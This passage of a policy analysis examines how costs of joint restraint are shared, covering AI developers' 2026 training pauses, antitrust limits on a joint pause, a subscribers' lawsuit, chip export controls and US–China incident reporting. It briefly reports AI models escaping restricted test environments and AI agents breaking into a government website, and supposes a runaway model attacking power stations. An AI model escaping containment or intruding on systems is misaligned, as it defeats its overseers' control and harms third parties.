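Researchers disagree about how much of a treaty's apparent effect is due to selection. One dispute concerned an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries which formally accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein answered in 2005 that these countries already differed from others before they accepted it. In reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) agreed that selection is a real problem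 but argued that a treaty can both attract well-behaved states and hold them to their promises later, and that von Stein's statistical method was unreliable.

Selection could also bias the finding on enforcement in either direction. Penalties would look more useful than they are if states accept them only when they already mean to obey, and less useful if states add them to treaties that they expect members to break. Hoffman and colleagues' figures cannot show which is more common.

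### Seven conditions, twelve cases

The earlier cases suggest seven conditions that might help an institution cover the costs of joint action. In the table, an asterisk marks an entry that counts against a condition, because the institution mostly worked without it or mostly failed despite having it.

| Case | Payers would suffer much of the harm | Money without fresh goodwill | Payment rule fixed before the loss | Loss easy to measure | Costly to refuse or leave | Losers have a voice | Monitoring | Result |
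|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American requisitions | Partly | No | Yes* | Yes* | No | Yes* | Yes* | Mostly failed |
| American federal taxes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly worked |
| Fur seal treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly worked |
| Rhine salt convention | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | No | No | Yes* | Mostly failed |
| Ozone fund | Yes | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly worked |
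| Loss and damage fund | No | No | No | No | No | Yes* | Yes* | Failing so far |
| League of Nations support | No | No | No | Yes* | No | Yes* | Yes* | Mostly failed |
| Gulf crisis aid | Yes | No* | No* | No* | Partly | No* | Partly | Worked for three countries |
| Coal and steel workers' aid | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly worked |
| Oil-spill funds | No* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked up to the limit |
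| Nordic clearing house | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* | No* | Paid in full |
| Cholera in Haiti | No | No | Yes* | Yes* | No | No | No | Mostly failed |

Many of these entries are debatable. The ozone treaty's trade bans, for example, penalised countries that stayed out but not donors that paid late. The cases are not a random sample, and the conditions tend to occur together, so twelve cases are too few to separate their effects. The American reactor pool is missing because no accident has yet made the owners share a large bill.

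The column on refusing or leaving is the only one without an asterisk. This matches the American experience, the review of treaties and the history of trade rules, so this factor has the best support of the seven. However, hindsight may make it look more important than it was, because an institution that works becomes more valuable to its members, who then lose more by leaving.

The first two conditions can partly replace each other. An inland refinery loses nothing from an oil spill, but its government makes it pay. Gulf states had no legal duty to pay Egypt, but an Iraqi victory might have harmed them far more than paying did. In every case that worked, the payers either had a strong interest in paying or could not easily refuse. But this is not enough, since Dutch money could not make France act under the Rhine convention.

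Monitoring does little unless members face consequences for what it reveals. Everyone could see which American states had not paid their quotas, just as everyone can see which governments have given nothing to the loss and damage fund. But enforcement also depends on monitoring. A trade ban on unmarked sealskins would have been useless if customs officers could not tell which skins were marked. Monitoring probably matters most where members can cheat in secret, which few of these payers could.

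Having a voice also helps much more when the speaker can withhold something the others need, as Buchanan and Tullock's voters could. Yugoslavia sat in the League's meetings, and developing countries have seats on the loss and damage fund's board, but neither could make anyone else pay. Canada and Japan did better because they could refuse to stop hunting. Even without such power, a voice may have some value, since Ostrom's evidence gives some reason to think that people obey rules more readily when they have helped to write them.

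Fixing the rule in advance and being able to measure the loss may also help, but the evidence for them is weaker. Haiti had a death toll and the United Nations had a fixed limit on compensation, yet most families received nothing. These conditions probably affect who gets the money more than whether there is any. For example, the oil funds pay claimants from different countries by the same rules, whereas the Gulf donors favoured their friends.

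### Which conditions can governments create?

A payment rule is easiest to create before anyone knows who will need it. When governments negotiated the oil-spill treaties, none of them knew where the next tanker would run aground, so each could think of its contribution as insurance. Climate damage is different because governments already know that Tuvalu is likely to receive money and Norway is likely to pay it. Governments that want a fair rule should therefore try to agree on it while most of them could still be either payer or victim.

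Institutions can also make a loss easier to measure, or avoid measuring it. The loss and damage fund could pay a fixed sum whenever a storm exceeded a certain strength. This would be quicker than assessing the damage, but it would overpay some victims and underpay others. Board seats and a right to complain are also easy to provide, as long as they come without a veto.

An independent income is harder to secure, although states have to grant it only once, because their legislatures give up some control over how much they pay. Rhode Island refused to grant one in 1782 for this reason. The American states accepted a federal tax after years of failed requisitions, and West European governments accepted the coal and steel levy after two wars. The oil-spill funds also followed a disaster. But disasters don't reliably have this effect, and the cholera epidemic in Haiti led to no guaranteed source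 of money for its victims.

Governments have least control over who suffers the harm. They can sometimes redraw boundaries to include everyone affected, as the Dutch water boards do, but no boundary will make a donor in Europe suffer a flood in Nepal. They can restrict trade to make refusal costly, but only if they already control something others want, such as London's market for sealskins. The United States could put pressure on Rhode Island because the small state depended on its neighbours' markets. If Rhode Island had been the largest economy of the thirteen, the Senate's bill might have frightened the other twelve more.

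## What does restraint cost AI companies, and can they share it by agreement?

In late 2026 the leading AI companies, much like the thirteen states under the Articles of Confederation, broadly agreed on what they all ought to do, but nobody could make any of them do it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI. All three are frontier AI developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their leaders warn that such models could escape human control. If one did, most of the people it harmed would have had no part in the decision to build it.

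### What a developer loses by slowing down alone

A new model begins with pretraining, a long and very expensive stage in which the model learns basic abilities from a huge amount of data. A developer that postpones pretraining will be selling an older model while its rivals release newer ones.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, the company stopped some of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model broke out of a closed test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again after a model escaped from another restricted environment on 20 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). OpenAI later said that the second pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*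 (2026), but did not put a figure on it.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, if Anthropic had one.

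The delay sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, though. Smaller research projects continue and make up for part of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the non-profit METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models' ability at well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic could make no progress for six weeks and still make about three-quarters more in a year than it did before.

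Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay, since other news may have moved the price. But Carolina Milanesi, an analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, had argued in September that investors were paying for Anthropic's credibility on safety. A developer without that reputation might have fared worse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed his company's own share sale, saying the safety problems made it a bad time to go public.

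Restraint could drive staff away or attract them. Researchers who want to work on the most powerful models may leave a company that holds back. But *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of VandeHei and Allen's column, reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals took an interest in the practice once they heard this. Slowing down also takes people away from other work. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

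An example with invented figures shows why a developer would much rather delay together with its rivals. Suppose there are four developers, and one delays its next model by six weeks. It loses $3 billion of sales. Its rivals pick up $2.5 billion of that, and the other $0.5 billion disappears because some customers buy nothing. The delay reduces the expected damage to the world by $4 billion, but the developer would have borne only 5 per cent of that damage, through lawsuits and lost trust. For one developer, in billions of dollars:

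| What happens | Change in its sales | Its share of the damage avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It delays alone | −3.0 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| All four delay | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| The other three delay and it carries on | +7.5 | +0.6 | +8.1 |

AI developers are more tempted to carry on than the dye-making states were, because a developer that keeps training while its rivals pause also takes their customers. A developer that delays together with its rivals loses only a sixth as much in sales as one that delays alone, because customers have no competitor to switch to. Members of a cartel profit for the same reason, so an agreement to delay makes restraint affordable but also legally risky.

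Anthropic followed similar reasoning in February 2026, when it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. This may be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others. The delay Anthropic chose nine months later was also a smaller commitment than the old pledge, because the company decides for itself when the delay ends.

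### What the developers want everyone to do

The public calls for a shared slowdown began with employees. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", so they were asking for the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company, wanted developers to start designing such arrangements before the government got involved.

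On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that developers give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that they seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to admit evaluators, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

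Using outside evaluators is the part of the plan that a company can most easily adopt alone, but even this has been difficult. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the companies for letting evaluators in but writes that the evaluators lack employees' full access, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Openness is therefore another drawback of restraint for companies, since an outsider who can check a safety claim can probably also learn how the model works.

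*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a possible law. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and to limit how quickly AI can be used to build better AI. Regulators could also block the training or release of a model that reached a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

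One of Amodei's proposals gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a company will accept if its rivals have to accept it too. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long, for a law that would bind everyone.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, they argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without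 knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the memo's argument that shared standards would spare careful companies "a competitive disadvantage".

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Then

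log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that did come next)

so a lower score is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent milestone. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model as someone choosing among 2.1.

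Perplexity is an objective number, which is useful for an agreement, but it would be hard to apply across companies because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code, so its rivals could not repeat the test unless it shared that sample, and anyone who trained on the sample would get a misleadingly good score. Perplexity also misses improvements that developers make after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, although they came out almost three years apart, so a limit based on perplexity would have allowed most of the progress between them.

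Constantin points out that the memo does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers stayed within it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. OpenAI did publish its own scores, which let competitors see where it stands, so it has already borne some of the cost of an agreement that does not exist yet.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Filling in those details could bring the companies into conflict with the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts apply the ban in two main ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn some kinds of agreement, such as those between competitors to fix prices, share out customers or limit output, without asking whether they did any good. Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, the plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The defendants can then offer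 a justification, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same thing with less harm.

A promise by four rivals not to train new models until January looks like a limit on output, which courts usually condemn under the per se rule without examining its effects. But courts hesitate to apply that rule to unfamiliar arrangements, and they usually judge industry safety standards under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's effects on competition. A shared testing standard that happened to delay some models would therefore be easier to defend than an agreement to stop training.

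Even under the rule of reason, the companies could not simply argue that racing is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price before a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so judges could not consider whether competition was bad for the public, and engineers who wanted an exception had to ask Congress.

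The Sherman Act protects competition in research as well as in sales. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled without admitting it. AI developers could argue that their case differs from the engineers' because the engineers' rule covered every job, however safe. An AI pause also differs from the carmakers' alleged agreement, which made cars dirtier, because a pause is supposed to make models safer. After the engineers' case, it is uncertain how much that second difference would help in court.

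A pause works best with a common starting date, a measurable limit, inspectors and a penalty for cheating, but those features would also help a plaintiff's lawyer prove that there was an agreement. Vague expressions of support are legally much safer, but they leave every developer free to carry on training.

The law also makes it hard for companies to share the burden fairly. A limit on capability stops the leader first, and its rivals can use the time to catch up. West's neighbours could pay it to close its dye workshops, but AI companies that paid the leader to hold back a model would be taking a serious legal risk. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* that drug companies can break antitrust law by paying makers of generic drugs to delay selling them.

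Amodei recognised the problem in September and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. American officials have replied that lawful cooperation on safety needs no exemption, and much useful cooperation is already lawful. For example, companies can exchange information about cyberattacks without restricting what any of them sells, and the federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that they did not regard such exchanges as a problem. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. But a favourable answer does not stop customers from suing, and the officials' reply does not settle whether a joint pause would be lawful, which is what the companies most need to know.

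Asking for legislation is much safer. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that jointly lobby the government, even when they want a law that would reduce competition. If Congress imposed a waiting period on every developer, the developers would not need to agree on one. Amodei preferred a law because he thought nothing else could make every company comply.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

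On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their allegations, which have not been proved, that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, and that this would reduce what subscribers get for their money.

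The plaintiffs can point to public statements. A court can infer an agreement when one company proposes a plan and its rivals knowingly go along with it. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all of them as recipients and asked them to impose certain conditions on other cinemas. They largely did as he asked, and the Supreme Court accepted this as evidence of a conspiracy.

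But the distributors changed how they did business, whereas it is unclear whether the AI companies did so because of anything they said on 12 September. Musk's whole endorsement was "Dario is right", and nobody announced a date or a limit. OpenAI's September pause followed the escape of one of its models, and METR found that Anthropic's development was speeding up. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement about competitive pressure. They may mean *Pacing the Frontier*, but its signatories were individual employees, not companies.

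The loss is also difficult to prove. Subscribers would have to show how much better their models would have been without the restraint. Suppose a court accepted that slower progress had made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 per cent less. Each subscriber would have lost $12 a year. Antitrust law triples damages, so ten million subscribers could together claim $360 million for each year. The companies would then bear the cost of their restraint to customers, but nobody would subtract the benefit to the people it had made safer. The plaintiffs themselves accept that AI development needs to slow down, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that slowing it harmed them. They object to private companies settling the matter among themselves.

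The case was at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and send the claims against it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate it. By early December, there were no reports of a ruling on whether the companies had broken the law.

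Four days earlier, a group of non-profits had sued the same four companies and Meta for the opposite reason. The non-profits want a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

### The White House accord

The companies' closest thing to a joint agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

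The signatories set these terms themselves, and each company can decide how seriously to take them. Subscribers, smaller developers and the people an accident might harm did not sign. A company that keeps its word pays for its own auditors and controls and absorbs the loss of any sales its caution causes, while one that ignores the accord avoids those costs and risks only its reputation.

None of the reported terms would compensate outsiders. If a model escaped and damaged another company's computers, the victim would still have to sue under ordinary law. Unlike American reactor owners, the signatories do not help pay for one another's accidents, so they have less reason to check one another's work. They still have some reason, because a serious accident at one company could bring harsh regulation for all of them, as the power companies feared after Three Mile Island.

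The accord sets no amounts, so it is impossible to say how much of the cost it covers. It may have done some good. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, though its promise to admit them predates its signing, and Amodei says the accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. Altman has suggested using the accord's promise of common standards as a basis for talks on perplexity. But by the beginning of December the accord had led to "no real enforcement", as Ya Libnan puts it.

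### Who can afford the rules

A law would solve the enforcement problem but might help the companies asking for it. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large company with a single family of models can easily absorb. Smaller companies often adapt models for many customers. If every model needed a $2 million assessment, the large company might pay $2 million, while a smaller one with 50 custom models would pay $100 million out of a much smaller income.

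This is a good argument against applying the same rules to everyone. Legislators can answer much of it by exempting small companies. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenues of more than $500 million a year. Legislators could also let a company that adapts a model rely on the original developer's assessment, unless the company has weakened the model's safeguards.

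Safety advocates reply instead that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and change them. If the advocates are right, exempting small companies would leave some of the risk uncovered. Legislators might have to base the exemption on what a model can do rather than on the size of the company that sells it.

Sacks's argument also applies less well to speed limits than to audits. A 60-day wait before using a new model for research sets back the company with the best model most, but might barely affect a start-up that adapts someone else's model for insurance firms. A capability limit could also help rivals catch up, because those that have not yet reached it can keep going while the leader waits.

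The risk of capture is probably greater if the leading companies write the technical standards themselves. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose electrical code many American states adopt as law, was to vote on a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes said that plastic gave off poisonous fumes in a fire. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued under the Sherman Act, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the largest steel-pipe maker could not escape liability by calling its campaign lobbying.

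## What would restraint cost states, and do today's international bodies carry any of it?

A government can spare its AI companies an antitrust case by ordering all of them to slow down. But developers abroad would not have to obey, so a government that held back alone would lose ground to rivals, just as a company that held back alone would have before the order.

### Who would bear the cost

The country in the lead has the most to give up. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that he did not want to open up American technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The lead may be shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023.

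Trump's ministers also regard the American lead in AI as a defence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-enabled attacks and said the best protection was for American developers to stay ahead (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous For Major Military Actions'*). He exaggerated China's role, since OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). But a country that fears such attacks still has a reason to keep its rivals from catching up.

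The country in second place has to accept a limit on how far it can rise. How the two share the burden depends on the kind of limit. Suppose that the United States is 12 months ahead and that both countries otherwise advance at the same speed:

| Rule | American lead when the rule ends |
|---|---|
| The United States alone stops for 6 months | 6 months |
| Both countries stop for 6 months | 12 months |
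| For 12 months, neither may go beyond today's American level | None |

The United States should therefore prefer a common pause, which preserves its lead, and China should prefer a ceiling, which lets it catch up. If the ceiling lasts longer than a year, it starts to set China back too, because China has to stop just when it might have overtaken the United States.

Any rule that outsiders can check also requires the inspected state to reveal some of its secrets. To confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, inspectors have to learn something about what its chips are doing, and an army or a spy agency may be using some of those chips. The loss of secrecy has limited agreements before. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests but could not agree how many times a year inspectors could visit suspicious sites. The Americans wanted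 seven visits and the Soviets offered three. They instead banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal.

States without frontier developers would wait longer for the benefits of new models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A pause might harm those regions less than it seems, because electricity, price or language is more likely to be limiting use there than the lack of a better model. A ban on releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, might hurt them more. States without frontier developers would also gain from having fewer accidents, and they may have no say in the testing meant to prevent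 them, as Australia had none in how OpenAI tested its agents.

Finally, every country that signs gives up some freedom to try its own rules. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. An international rule makes an early mistake harder to correct, because many governments have to agree to change the rule. While countries keep different rules, they can learn from one another's results.

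This is a good reason to coordinate only where coordination is worth most. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, compares nine policy areas by whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape strict rules by moving, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national rules need to work together. It finds strong benefits from international action on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, the oversight of firms that provide computing power, and tracing where content came from. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the sources of training data, bias and the distribution of chips. Yet governments have so far imposed their most expensive restraint on chips.

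### What chip export controls have cost

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on equipment in 2023. These controls are a poor model of mutual restraint because their purpose is to slow China down, but they show who loses when governments hold back a technology and whether anyone compensates them.

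Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had made a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the earlier rules. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell even this chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. It sold $46.7 billion that quarter, so the forecast loss was about 15 per cent of what it might otherwise have sold. Nvidia could easily bear this loss because its sales elsewhere were growing fast.

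The losses of allied suppliers are harder to measure. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In January 2024 it expected new restrictions to affect 10 to 15 per cent of its sales to China. Its sales to China rose that year because Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of older machines that were still legal. ASML may still have lost sales because of the restrictions, but nobody can calculate the loss from its accounts.

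China also retaliated against a company that had not made the decision. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, another American firm. Micron said that more than a tenth of its worldwide revenue was at risk. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that American officials wanted South Korea to discourage its chipmakers from filling the gap if China banned Micron.

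Neither the American nor the Dutch government set up a fund to repay companies for Chinese sales lost through the controls. Both have given chip companies other help, but none of it depends on how much a company lost. The United States subsidises new factories, and in 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around ASML's headquarters, mainly so that the company would not expand abroad.

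The US government has found a way to earn money from exceptions to its chip export controls. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. This gives the government a financial reason to grant more exceptions, whatever it thinks of the risk.

So far it has had few to grant. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, but Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while trying to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Some of Nvidia's lost customers may therefore never come back, even if the controls end.

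The newest restrictions will hurt outsiders too. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad. The owners of those data centres will lose Chinese customers because of a decision they had no vote in. The rule also increases scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

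### Why a government might keep quiet about an AI accident

Reporting an accident with an AI model can hurt the country that reports it, as South Africa found when it reported a new virus variant. Foreign customers may stop buying the model, and victims may claim damages. AI adds a further danger because a useful report explains what the model did and how it got past its safeguards. A rival could use the report to learn how capable the model is, and perhaps how to attack the company that built it.

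In money alone, a government gains by reporting if

cost of reporting < chance that others find out × cost of being found out

Suppose, with invented figures, that a report would cost the country $300 million and being caught hiding the accident would cost $1 billion. If the model has spread to computers abroad, others may have a 60 per cent chance of tracing the accident. Silence then has an expected cost of $600 million, so the government would do better to report. If the model never left its developer's network, the chance may be 5 per cent and the expected cost only $50 million, so the government would do better to stay silent. But the contained accident could be the more useful one to know about, since developers elsewhere may be about to make the same mistake.

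The reporting of nuclear accidents has followed this logic. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing in public about the explosion at Chernobyl for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Governments then quickly agreed on a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents, but it covers only accidents whose radiation crosses or may cross a border, which neighbours would probably detect anyway.

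The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up what a White House fact sheet calls a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Each would report incidents to its main rival, which could use an admission against it. For example, if China reported that one of its models had escaped, the report would support Bessent's claim that Chinese models are dangerous and might lead to tighter chip controls.

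The channel could still be very useful if a runaway American model started attacking Chinese power stations, because the Chinese government might think that the United States had ordered the attack. The American government would then have a strong reason to report the incident, since a misunderstanding could be far worse than embarrassment. Bessent has said that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

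Even a willing government can share only the information it has. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled, and the White House accord that AI companies signed in September does not require them to report to a regulator. China's government, by contrast, can demand almost anything from a technology company, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that have no power to inspect a company's records.

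Lee and Hedlin therefore want the United States to make testing and reporting compulsory, and China to connect its officials with people who understand the models. These are sensible first steps, and neither government needs the other's permission to take them. But a government that receives more reports from companies can still decide not to pass them on, so the temptation to hide an accident would remain.

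By mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What the existing bodies can pay for

Several international bodies now deal with advanced AI, but they have little money to spend on anyone's losses:

| Body | What it can spend money on | Who pays | Which cost it covers |
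|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Nothing announced | Each government pays its own officials | Part of the cost of negotiating |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China's proposal did not settle this | China's proposal did not settle this | Possibly poorer countries' late access to AI |
| UN scientific panel | Scientific reports | The United Nations, which provides its staff | Part of the cost of agreeing on the facts |
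| National AI institutes | Testing models, research | Each country's taxpayers | Part of the cost of verification |
| Pax Silica | No common fund announced | Each member pays for itself | Part of the cost of coordinating supply chains |

Almost everything in the last column is an agreement cost. The members' burden, such as a lost lead or a chipmaker's lost sales, remains with the states and firms that incur it, and outsiders still bear any harm done to them.

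The national institutes do the most practical work. They test models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them safer, and several belong to an international network that shares methods. Their budgets have little to do with the size of their countries' AI industries. Lee and Hedlin give the American institute's budget as $15 million a year, while the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts it at about $10 million. The British institute gets between $80 million and $90 million. Canada gave its institute C$50 million for its first five years, or about US$7 million a year.

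Britain therefore spends six to eight times as much as the United States, and around 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford University figures that Lee and Hedlin cite. This reverses the pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO, where the largest ally paid more than its share. American companies do much of their own testing, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in total effort. But a company has a stake in the results of its own tests, and other countries that want independent testing depend heavily on British taxpayers.

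Britain also pays for much of the work of agreeing on the evidence. Staff at its institute help run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. China is on the list of governments and organisations that nominated advisers to the report, but the United States is not. The report makes no recommendations, including on how governments should divide the costs of acting on its findings.

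The UN has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel has no money to compensate countries that wait longer for AI or lose sales. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has separately called for a $3 billion fund to provide skills, data and computing power in developing countries. Like the loss and damage fund, it would depend on voluntary contributions.

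China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered to host it in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to help countries share AI technology, especially with the developing world, and to bring their rules closer together. Sharing would address what countries lose by waiting for AI, but it would do less for the leading country, which would be sharing its advantage. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), Xi Jinping also promised $20 million in November 2026 to support cooperation among the 21 members of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, which would be less than $1 million each if shared equally.

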